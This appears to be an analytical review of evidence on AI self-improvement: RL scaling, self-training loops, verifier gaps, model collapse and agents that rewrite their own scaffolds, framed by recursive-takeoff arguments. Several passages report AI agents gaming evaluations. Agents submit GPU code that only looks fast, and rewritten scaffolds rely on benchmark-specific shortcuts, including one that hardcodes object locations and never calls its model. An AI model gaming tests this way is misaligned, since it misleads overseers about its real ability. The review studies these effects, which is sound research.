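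The ceiling is also specific to one model and one set of problems. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute, so pretraining and RL are partly complements. Progress per year also depends on how fast RL compute grows, and it started small. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for RL on its model R1-Zero as for pretraining, and OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. RL compute cannot keep growing that fast once it makes up most of a developer's training compute.

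### More attempts and longer reasoning

A trained model can also use more compute on each question. The simplest way is to try many times and let a verifier pick out a correct answer. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows.

The curve is much flatter when averaged over many problems. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, or 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. The model solves the easy problems first, and the ones that remain have a very small $p$, much as rare patterns remain in pretraining. The failure rate also can't fall below the share of problems that the model can never solve.

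Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured such gains on real software repairs. One model's success rate on the SWE-bench Lite benchmark rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when tests could identify a working repair. Without an automatic test, picking the most common answer stopped helping after a few hundred attempts. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer will be the most common.

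The alternative is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer. Which option is cheaper depends on how often people use the model. If reasoning adds one cent to the cost of every answer, and the equivalent extra pretraining costs \$100 million, then reasoning is cheaper until the model has given ten billion answers.

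### Moving along a curve and moving the curve

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong post written nearly a decade after Yudkowsky's essay, interprets the power laws as a sign that his $k$ is below one. It argues that if ever more compute and data bring only modest gains, scaling up existing models is unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff. But as the post acknowledges, $k$ also depends on how much additional compute a more accurate agent can obtain, which a loss curve does not measure. The argument also does not account for better learning algorithms, which shift the curve.

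How much this helps depends on which constant changes. Suppose an agent finds ten successive improvements that each give it 10% more effective compute. Together they multiply its effective compute by $1.1^{10}$, or 2.6. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this cuts the reducible loss by about 5% at any budget. Now suppose it finds a single improvement that raises $\alpha$ to 0.06 and leaves the loss at the baseline budget unchanged.

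| Compute relative to baseline | Loss cut from ten 10% gains | Loss cut from the higher exponent | Effective compute gained from the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 0% | none |
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 6.7% | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7% | 12.9% | 16 times |

Below about 120 times the baseline, the ten small improvements are better. An agent that tests its ideas in low-compute runs and keeps whatever scores highest would therefore discard the idea that helps more at full scale. Khatri and colleagues saw this in RL, where small batches did better at first and then fell behind. To avoid this, they compare fitted curves instead of scores. That requires longer runs, and the previous fits show how easily a curve can give wrong predictions outside the range of its data.

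### Which kind was past progress?

Most improvements that researchers have checked shift the curve without changing its exponent. Ferbach and colleagues developed a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and found that the standard one needs up to 40% more compute to reach the same loss. But in their double power law, all five optimizers they tested had a large-scale exponent of 0.029 or 0.030. One possible exception in their survey is a 2025 method for setting up a network before training, which raised the exponent from 0.051 to 0.056. If that difference held over a millionfold increase in compute, it would reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about four.

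Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and swapped out its modern components one at a time. Most components cut the compute needed for the same performance by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

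Next they trained both types of network at a range of sizes. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of the transformer, and to reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times. By contrast, a transformer without the post-2017 improvements had almost the same exponent as a modern one. At a large training budget of 2023, the extrapolated gain is a factor of 352 from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and 3.7 from the better balance of network size and data that Hoffmann's group found. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain of about 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale.

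This conflicts with *From AGI to ASI*, which credits many small improvements for most of the gains. The experiments support the view that a few changes mattered most, but only when extrapolated very far. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget was about a million times the compute at which the fits begin. A modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change the factor of 352 considerably, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have narrowed the gap. When they varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two changes still made up most of the total.

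Estimates of the yearly rate also differ. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 and the rate at 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues get 2.1 times a year from their total of 3,360. Some of this difference comes from how the rates were calculated, since a factor of 22,000 over eleven years is only 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the older total may be about ten times too high, because newer models also tend to use more compute and the method cannot fully separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. That correction would lower the older rate to 2.0 times a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adds that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost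 a factor of ten.

The lowest rate comes from a direct experiment in which Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, using at most $10^{19}$ operations per run. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain, and the two together improved by 1.57 times a year.

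Patel and Han describe the gains from data and from models as mostly independent because they nearly add up when measured in benchmark points. The gains combine less well when measured in compute. The joint gain is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while the product of the separate gains is 44 times. They also expect different results for large models. Careful filtering helps a small model with little capacity to spare, whereas many innovations in model design kept very large runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment cannot detect. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web archive, so the gains from filtering it must eventually run out.

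Even with perfect measurement, the rate of efficiency growth would depend on the baseline researchers choose. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers with the same efficient design, in which only the amount of compute increases from one model to the next. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Because the design never changes, the 63% growth comes entirely from using more compute, which increases the design's advantage over LSTMs.

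An agent with a fixed budget cannot make that kind of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ operations, the algorithmic gains of the whole period may have been worth only a factor of 20. Cunningham and colleagues show what this implies for automated research with an extreme model, in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. In this model, an agent could greatly improve its algorithms but perform little better until it acquired enough hardware to use them.

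## Why do models trained on their own outputs level off?

An agent that has run out of new text can still write its own training examples. It trains on the answers a verifier accepts, and the new model repeats the process.

### Gains from one round to the next

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this loop in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it a few worked examples and thousands of questions with known answers. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and they kept the reasoning only if the answer was correct. They then fine-tuned the original model on this reasoning and used the result for the next round.

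This loop stops once the model solves no new training questions, because a failed question adds nothing to the training set. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question it had failed, asked it for reasoning that led to that answer, and added the reasoning to the training set without the hint. At the start, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and longer numbers almost never. After 16 rounds, it was right on 89.5% of sums of numbers with up to five digits. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5% before levelling off.

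In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta tried self-training without known answers. Their "self-rewarding" version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, wrote several replies to each request, graded them itself, and trained on pairs of high-graded and low-graded replies. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and to 20.4% after another, so the gains barely shrank. But a language model judged these comparisons, and the average reply more than doubled in length. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mind the Gap* that changes in length can make a model look more improved than it is.

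The gains shrink much faster in a test whose answers researchers can check. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used Knights and Knaves puzzles in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. The solver of these puzzles has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. In each round, Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight answers to every puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. It then trained on pairs of answers, one that it had mostly judged right and one that it had mostly judged wrong. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

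| Self-labelled rounds | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | – |
| 1 | 40.7% | 9.7 points |
| 2 | 43.3% | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 44.1% | 0.8 points |

Every round took roughly the same compute because it reused the same puzzles, so the gain per unit of compute fell about twelvefold from the first round to the third. Even this may be too favourable, because Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for accepting an answer and the table follows the best one in each round. In the third round, the other three thresholds left the model worse than it was after the second.

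### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own answers only if it judges them better than it produces them. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of model $f$'s answers, and $J(f[w])$ the average score after a verifier has reweighted them, for example by discarding the ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{gap} = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

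Suppose a model answers every question correctly 40% of the time, and accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 64% are correct, a gap of 24 points over the model's original 40%. If training copies the accepted answers perfectly, the next model scores 64%, and two more rounds with the same verifier raise the score to 83% and then 93%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, so the score approaches 100%.

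So a verifier's mistakes can explain a plateau far below a perfect score only if they are consistent, meaning that on some questions the model is more likely to accept a wrong answer than the right one. Suppose that on one question the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, but accepts it only 40% of the time and its usual wrong answer 80% of the time. Training on the accepted answers then cuts the share of right answers to 18% after one round and 10% after two. Over many rounds the model becomes either always right or always wrong on each question, and its average score settles at the share of questions where it is more likely to accept the right answer than any wrong one.

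Song and colleagues saw something like this when they ran the loop on grade-school maths problems, using four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four models. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognize rare correct answers, and so settled on wrong ones.

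Larger models did not keep improving for more rounds, but they may gain more before they stop. With the more stable verification methods, the gap, measured as a share of the room for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. Some small models had no gap under most of the methods.

A task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a model to check. A completed sudoku is quick to check, but on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models improved much when they filtered their own answers. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1%, and filtering did not help.

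On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. But models can sometimes recognize a fact that they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize the correct answer before they could produce it, and this difference usually disappeared with more training. Training on unrelated facts then brought the difference back, because the models lost the ability to produce an answer sooner than the ability to recognize it. Self-training can use this gap only if the correct answer appears among the model's own attempts, because the verifier can only accept answers that the model has written.

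### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. But it can reduce the compute the model needs to produce outputs it could already find through compute-intensive sampling. They call this sharpening.

In the simplest case studied, the verifier's score for an answer is the probability that the model itself gives it. Calculating this for one answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. A practical method is to sample many answers, keep the most probable one, and train on it. The model counts as sharpened on a question once it gives its most probable answer nearly every time.

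The cost depends on how rarely the model produces that answer at the start. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives its most probable answer $y^*$ to question $x$. If this is 1/10 for half of the questions and 1/1,000 for the rest, $C$ is 505, nearly all of it due to the harder half. To sharpen the model on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, the number of samples it needs is, apart from logarithmic factors, about

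$$m \approx \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\log|\Pi|$ is the capacity of the class of models that training can choose from. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many samples. In the worst case, no method that draws the same number of answers for every question can do better. A method that draws more answers for harder questions needs only twice as many samples to halve $\varepsilon$.

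Sharpening therefore takes more compute as it proceeds. It ends once the model always gives its most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong.

The puzzle experiment broadly fits this account. Over three rounds, the share of puzzles the model solved in one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The 78% is weak evidence of the model's ability, since a puzzle with four people has only 16 possible answers. Random guessing would solve about 60% of the test puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

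The results on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, are better evidence because guessing rarely works there. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on more general questions, and over three rounds the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 75.8% to 78.3%. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 94%.

### An exponential approach to a limit

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose a formula for how a model improves during self-training. They track its uncertainty $U_s$, which is the average negative log-probability of its answers, and the uncertainty $U_v$ of the best answers that pass its own checks. They assume that the gap between the two, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives both of them down:

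$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b)$$

They also assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the answers catch up with the checking and the gap shrinks. The uncertainty then approaches a limit exponentially:

$$U_s(t) = U_{s,\infty} + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

$G_0$ is the gap at the start and $G_\infty = b/k$ is the gap at the end. Suppose the gap shrinks from 0.4 to zero. If checking never improves ($\beta = 0$), the model's uncertainty falls by 0.4 in total. If checking improves half as fast as the answers, uncertainty falls by 0.8. If checking improves 90% as fast, uncertainty falls by 4, but it approaches its limit ten times more slowly than when checking never improves. If checking kept pace with the answers, the gap would never close, and uncertainty would fall at a steady rate until it reached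 zero. The levelling off comes from the assumption that answers improve faster than checking ($\alpha > \beta$). Sun and colleagues choose this form to match what researchers have observed, because deriving it from how neural networks learn is too hard at present.

They report exponential curves for several models and datasets. The accuracies in the puzzle experiment also fit such a curve, with each gain about 0.3 times the one before. If that continued, all later rounds together would add about a third of a point. But three gains with margins of error of around two points would fit almost any flattening curve. Uncertainty is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because it falls even when a model becomes surer of its wrong answers.

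The puzzle experiment may have slowed even though the gap in accuracy between accepted answers and all answers was growing. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the original model judged 55 correctly, and after one round of self-training it judged 72 correctly. At those error rates, on puzzles with two or three people, about 67% of accepted answers would be correct in the first round, compared with 62% of all answers. In the second round, the figures would be 89% and 71%. The sample is small, but the second round gained much less than the first, and a likely reason is that every round used the same easy puzzles, which may have had little more to offer for solving harder ones.

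### How much true labels help

Qi and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with true labels in place of its own judgments.

| Training | Accuracy with own labels | Accuracy with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| The same, then puzzles with 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

In both cases, training on the model's own labels produces 62% of the gain from training on true labels. Qi and colleagues put the difference at 8 to 13 points, but they compare every self-trained model, including those that never trained on the harder puzzles, with the 53.3% result.

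The true labels mattered most on the harder puzzles. The model also reached 53.3% when it used its own labels on the easy puzzles and true labels on the harder ones. When these were swapped, it reached at most 48.0%. Sun and colleagues conclude from their model and tests that a limited amount of outside help is worth about the same whenever it arrives. The puzzle results suggest otherwise, although they can't separate the effect of timing from that of difficulty.

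Two rounds of training on its own labels brought the model to 43.3%. A single round with true labels on the same easy puzzles then raised it to 52.6%. The model could still learn from those puzzles, so the quality of its own labels had been limiting it.

Larger models may depend less on true labels. When the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 criticized and revised its answers before training on them, it scored 52.8%, against 53.6% with true labels. The same method did not improve the 1-billion-parameter version. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4-billion-parameter version, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers but made 12 right ones wrong. All of these models are far smaller than those of the leading developers, so the experiment does not show how well self-labelling would work for the largest models.

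A model that writes its own harder questions still has trouble labelling them correctly. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, one copy of a model writes questions that another copy can answer about half the time, and the second copy's most common answer becomes the label. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round, then to 48.4 in the second and 49.1 in the third. As the questions became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63%.

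### Model collapse

A model that trains on everything it writes, without a verifier, can get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this in *Nature* in 2024 as model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words that a model writes, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance of not containing the word, in which case the next model never learns it and can't pass it on.

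Keeping the original data limits the damage. Suppose each "model" is just an estimate of an average, based on $n$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the first estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If each later model sees only $n$ outputs of the one before, every generation adds another $\sigma^2/n$, and the error grows without limit. If the outputs instead accumulate alongside the original data, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the total and adds $\sigma^2/(nk^2)$. The error variance then never exceeds

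$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression in 2024 and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in small language models. But the later estimates in this example are still worse than the first. For the model to improve, the loop needs a way to distinguish good outputs from bad ones as well as a way to prevent collapse.

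### Progress with an outside verifier

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks verifiers by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's judgment of its own work at the bottom. The survey notes that the strongest self-improvement so far has come from the most reliable verifiers.

Board games are the clearest example. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. Before each move it searched through many possible continuations, and its network trained to imitate the moves the search selected. A better network also improved the search, so the network always had a stronger player to imitate.

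After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, its network was rated 3,055. The gap between its play with and without search was still more than 2,000 points, whereas the gap in the maths experiments closed within three rounds.

Even with perfect verification, returns to compute diminish. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained Hex agents with a wide range of compute budgets. Once an agent had enough compute to start learning, every tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, until it played perfectly. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games.

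Proof checkers such as Lean are similarly reliable verifiers for mathematics, which also has an endless supply of harder problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although it needed up to three days for a problem. Like Zelikman and colleagues' loop, AlphaProof can't learn from a problem it never solves. When it was stuck, it generated variants of the problem and learned from the ones it could settle.

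Running a program is also a useful check, but tests may miss errors. Absolute Zero (2025) writes its own programming tasks, attempts them, and runs the code to check the results. Average scores on coding and maths benchmarks rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Such gains may not carry over to other tasks. When Qi and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on Knights and Knaves, it solved 8.5% of the puzzles, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size and family solved 18.1%. They caution that the comparison is not controlled, because the two models had different starting points.

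An agent can also look for new data instead of relying on a better verifier. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a web crawler that predicts which pages will help most in pretraining. A model trained on the crawler's selection achieved over 95% of the performance of one trained on an ideal selection, though the crawler had fetched only 21% of the pages.

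### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier raises scores along the S-shaped curves that Khatri and colleagues measured, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when they had enough attempts. This suggests that the training had only made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. But when Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, it solved some problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts.

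Part of the disagreement comes from counting anything a model might produce as an ability it already has. Before training, AlphaGo Zero's network played almost at random, so a brilliant game was possible but had a negligible probability. If a model finds a certain proof once in a million attempts, an agent that can make only 1,000 attempts effectively cannot prove the theorem. Training that raises the success rate to one in 100 gives that agent an ability it did not have before.

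The agent has only a 0.1% chance of finding the proof in 1,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly have no success to train on. It has to start with easier problems that it sometimes solves, and move on to harder ones as its success rate rises. This requires problems of increasing difficulty and a verifier that stays reliable on the hardest ones.

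## Do agents that rewrite their own code keep finding improvements?

An agent can also improve without training, by rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model. It proposes a change to its own code, runs the new version on a set of tasks, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Proposing a change usually takes much less compute than testing it, because testing requires running the agent on many tasks, often several times each.

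In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), an early system that rewrites its own code. It starts with a short program called the improver, which takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver then does the same to its own source code. With GPT-4, the improver's average results rose over successive rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they fell.

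In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code while its model stays fixed. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can build on any of them, so a change that lowers the score may still lead to a better agent later. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test of coding in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

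### Ninety-nine proposals in eight days

In both results, it is hard to tell whether the agent is better or has only used more compute or adapted to its test. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out these last two explanations in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, which makes an AI research agent, and they were testing the company's own system, AIDE².

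AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model or improving the scaffold of another agent. It has a fixed dollar budget for each task and gets a public score for every solution it tries. When the budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions, then rewrites the best version so far. The new version replaces that one only if it gets a higher grade. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade cannot come from a larger budget. The inner agent also cannot tune its solutions to the hidden scores, because it never sees them.

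The run started from a pared-down copy of an older Weco agent and lasted eight days. The outer loop accepted seven of 99 proposals, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. It took six proposals to find the first two improvements and another 79 to find the other five. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

The average accepted change added 0.011 to the grade, which is not much more than the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that Srikanth and colleagues treat as noise. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate that luck alone would produce an average of 4.2 acceptances from 99 proposals, assuming that no proposal is better than the starting agent and each grade has an independent random error. Under the same assumptions, seven or more acceptances would occur about one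 time in nine. Two further runs of AIDE² produced two and four accepted changes, which luck could easily explain.

Four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes provide better evidence that the main run found real improvements. ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of data-science competitions, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research projects. On WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem that was not among the tasks used to compute the grade.

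| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The rewritten agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by more than noise is likely to explain. But on three of them, nearly all of the gain had come by step 47. The last two accepted changes clearly helped only on ALE-Bench, where they added 77 points to the 177 from the first five. So returns diminished on new tasks even though the loop kept accepting changes.

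The final agent's lead over Weco's own agent is less impressive. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, it is within the margin of error. On ALE-Bench, Weco's agent scored slightly below the starting agent, so it was a weak baseline. The WeatherBench 2 comparison uses only one task, which each agent attempted three times.

Many of the accepted changes fixed weaknesses that an engineer would recognize. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so it rarely explored anything else. The final agent chooses among five strategies according to how well each has done, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. The starting agent also put its whole history into most prompts, which sometimes grew too long for the model to read. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which makes its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run and allows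 more attempts within a fixed budget.

Other changes did less. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed which solution the agent chose. Another change fixed a scoring script that failed a whole task whenever one test case failed. Part of the rise in the grade may therefore come from the corrected scoring, although this cannot explain the gains on the other benchmarks.

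The agents also became less likely to cheat, although the grade did not measure cheating. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, then ran that code inside real training programs. They counted a result as cheating if the code crashed there or kept less than half of its measured speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% after step 47 and 32% after step 85. There were only 38 cases, so the drop from 39% to 32% is a difference of three cases.

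### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues call the eight-day run recursive because each round started from the last accepted version. But Weco's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the editing and stayed the same throughout. The improved agents, which ran on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, never carried out a round themselves, so the run was not recursive in the sense of an improved agent making the next improvement.

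They then tested the recursive version directly in what they call an ignition test. Starting from the version accepted at step 47, they ran the outer loop for another 50 steps, three times with that version as the editor and three times with Weco's own agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but results varied too much between runs for them to conclude that either editor was better, and they did not have the budget for enough more runs to settle it.

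The test does suggest that progress had become harder. The original run had already reached 0.778 after about the same number of steps from the same version. Neither a new editor nor several fresh starts raised the average grade much above that.

Comparisons like this are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Ninety describe their system as recursively self-improving, and 26 of these claim that the improver itself became better. Most of the 26 report some related comparison, but only four run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. STOP, one of the four, had mixed results. In MetaRSI, another of the four, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2.

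Without such a comparison, the size of successive gains is weak evidence of how good the improver is. Suppose an improver raises a rough agent from 40% to 60%, and its successor then raises that agent from 60% to 70%. The gain has halved, but the successor could still be the better improver, since it might have raised the rough agent to 75%. Gains can also grow while the improver stays the same, if it reaches a version of the agent that is easier to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that if each version of the agent is modified only by its own improver, no amount of data from ordinary runs can separate changes in the improver from changes in how easy the agent is to improve.

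The audit also found that few studies checked whether a run's success was due to luck. Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select changes, but only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns of the loop. These figures may be too high, because an AI assistant proposed most of the classifications. In a random sample that a person classified independently, the shares were 45% and 14%.

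### Rewriting the scaffold or trying again

An agent that tests many versions of itself also attempts the same tasks many times. An alternative is to leave the scaffold alone and spend the same compute on repeated attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They tested three models, each with a budget of five rounds.

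| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Scaffold rewritten over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Rewriting the scaffold slightly lowered the average when there were no tests to show which attempts had succeeded. With tests, rewriting helped a little, but making five separate attempts helped far more. That comparison somewhat favors the separate attempts, because the tests pick out a successful one from the five, while the rewritten scaffold gets only one attempt. But even when Wang and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the five rounds of rewriting had solved it, rewriting reached only 79.0%.

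Improving the scaffold could still be a better use of compute. Making five attempts takes five times as much compute on every future task, while an agent can rewrite its scaffold once and then use it thousands of times. This works only if the rewrite also helps on new tasks. Wang and colleagues checked this by rewriting the scaffold on 45 tasks, choosing a version on ten others and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the rewrite. With so few test tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points, but they saw no sign of a large one.

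Rewriting worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent adapted its scaffold separately to each game and could write new tools as it played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 this way, compared with 43.3 when it refined its play with a fixed scaffold and the same number of moves. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. On five longer games from another benchmark, the gains were 13% and 8.5%. The games give frequent feedback and leave a lot of room for improvement, whereas on Terminal-Bench a basic scaffold is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. But a scaffold adapted to one game may not help with the next, so these results do not show that an agent can keep improving in general.

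Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure where the gains from rewriting come from. They gave the original scaffold as much compute as the rewritten one to see how much of the gain came from compute alone. They also searched the rewritten code for shortcuts that worked only on that test, and disabled them. In 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, such shortcuts explained 54% of it on average, and extra compute 14%. At most a third of the gain was left for improvements that might help elsewhere.

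One of the extreme shortcuts came from an agent that had to do household chores in a simulated home, using a language model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Its code grew from 66 lines to 503, including a table of where objects such as tomatoes and soap usually are. Its success rate reached 100%, and the final version never called the language model.

In most of these cases, a stronger model rewrote a weaker model's scaffold. Ding and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own scaffold on three benchmarks. Its score on a set of maths questions rose by 48.6 points, but the entire gain came from shortcuts. It improved modestly on a test of creativity, with three quarters of the gain coming from extra compute, and did not improve on SWE-bench.

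AIDE² did better than this on new tasks, and its design may explain why. It chose changes by their results on hidden data from a varied set of tasks, so a table of facts about one benchmark would have helped little. It also began with an agent that had obvious flaws to fix.

### How much do later rounds of revision add?

Coding agents revise programs for other people more often than they revise their own code. Both involve a similar loop of changes and tests, but much more data is available on revising programs for others. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software faults. Each model ran each task five times with each of three kinds of feedback, for a total of 1,650 runs.

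| Average gain in the share of tests passed | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |

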